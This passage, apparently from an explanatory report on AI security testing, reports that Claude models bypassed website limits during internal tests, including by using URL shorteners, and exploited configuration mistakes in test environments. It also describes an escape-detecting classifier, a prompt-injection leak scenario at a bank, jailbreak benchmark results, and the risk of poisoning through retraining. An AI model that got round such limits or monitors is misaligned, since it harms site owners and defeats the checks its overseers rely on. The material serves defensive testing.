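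Anthropic considered the real-world impact of the October cases minimal, and much less severe than that of the cybersecurity incidents. It still suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the suspension will last until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic thinks clearer test instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but points out that people also give agents ambiguous tasks in everyday use.

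The suspension seems right, because the owners of those websites had not agreed to take part. But without live access, testers are less likely to discover tricks like the one with URL shorteners, and customers may see them first.

A bank can get much of the realism with less of the risk by running its real software on websites and accounts it owns. It could fill the accounts with invented customers and send all the agent's traffic through a gateway that allows only approved destinations. The gateway should check each link's final destination, since a shortened address can hide it. The limits would then hold even if the agent misunderstood its instructions.

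The bank also needs a way to stop the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The same review found that models had used configuration mistakes in Anthropic's test environments, though none led to a breach of outside systems. A tester should therefore check that the environment is properly isolated before running an agent in it.

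### How a field failure becomes a new test

A factory can learn only from failures that someone notices. None of the organisations affected by the July incidents had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. Anthropic initially missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because its first search of test records overlooked a set of tests with internet access. It found the incident while preparing records for an outside evaluator, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A month without reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure, unless the organisation has tested its ability to detect them.

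Suppose a bank customer hides an instruction in a complaint, and the bank's model puts another customer's balance in its reply. The bank could turn this leak into a test in five steps.

1. **Contain it.** The bank switches off the lookup tool or returns to an earlier version. It saves the complaint, the model's tool calls and the version of every component.
2. **Reproduce it.** Testers repeat the attack in an isolated copy, with invented customer details. They find out whether the model, the filter or the tool's permissions allowed the leak, or some combination of them.
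3. **Vary it.** They write new versions with other wording, in other languages and in other places, such as an attachment. Developers see half of these, and the testers keep the rest hidden.
4. **Repair it.** The team fixes the cause, preferably with a stricter permission, and the new version goes through the whole gate.
5. **Spread it.** The original attack joins the fixed list that runs on every change. The bank also tries the attack on its other models.

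The third step matters because a repaired model may have learned to resist only the original wording. The release gate's rules on sample size and independent attempts apply to the hidden versions too.

The 2025 competition followed a similar process on a larger scale. Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept 4,700 of them as a benchmark. When they ran it on 19 models, one attack per behaviour broke the policy for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. After ten attacks, the figure was close to 100% for most models, including some that had not been in the competition. The rates are high partly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private and add attacks from future competitions, which should make it harder for developers to train models on the benchmark.

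Failures found after deployment are riskier to use as training data than as tests. An attacker can send the bank hundreds of strange complaints, hoping it will train the next version on them. Adding these complaints to the tests does little harm, but a person should review anything that goes into the training set.

### Retraining automatically when accuracy falls

Bouras and colleagues automated the whole response using Kubeflow, an open-source platform for training and deploying models. Their system stores the digit classifier's original accuracy as a baseline. If accuracy on incoming data falls more than 5% below that baseline, the system starts adversarial training and deploys the retrained model. The fine-tuned models in the earlier table came from this kind of retraining.

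The researchers trained the new model with PGD but reported its accuracy only under FGSM, a weak attack. The 83.27% figure therefore probably overstates how well the model would do against a determined attacker. Handwritten digits are also among the easiest images to defend.

A larger problem is that the system must measure its own accuracy. The altered images in the experiment came from a dataset with known labels, but a deployed classifier receives images without labels. The study does not explain how the system would detect a drop in accuracy. People could label a daily sample, or the system could wait until the correct answers are known, as when a cardholder disputes a payment, though that can take weeks.

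Even with perfect labels, the trigger would miss a selective attacker. Suppose the classifier's accuracy is normally 99% and drops to 33.43% on attacked images. Average accuracy would fall by five percentage points only if more than about 7.6% of all images were attacked. An attacker who altered one image in 1,000 would never trigger retraining. But thick fog could trigger it, and the system would then train against an attack that had not happened.

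Choosing a training budget is also difficult. Bouras and colleagues conclude that it should match or slightly exceed the attacker's budget, but an operator usually learns the latter only by studying the attack. At the largest attack budget, a training budget of 0.30 gave slightly lower accuracy under direct attack than one of 0.20.

In the scenario, an insider can copy the model and upload data to the registry that holds the training sets. Automatic retraining could let the insider poison the next version, so the retraining job should accept only training data with a valid signature. A fall in accuracy is a good reason to start retraining, but the retrained model should still go through the release gate.
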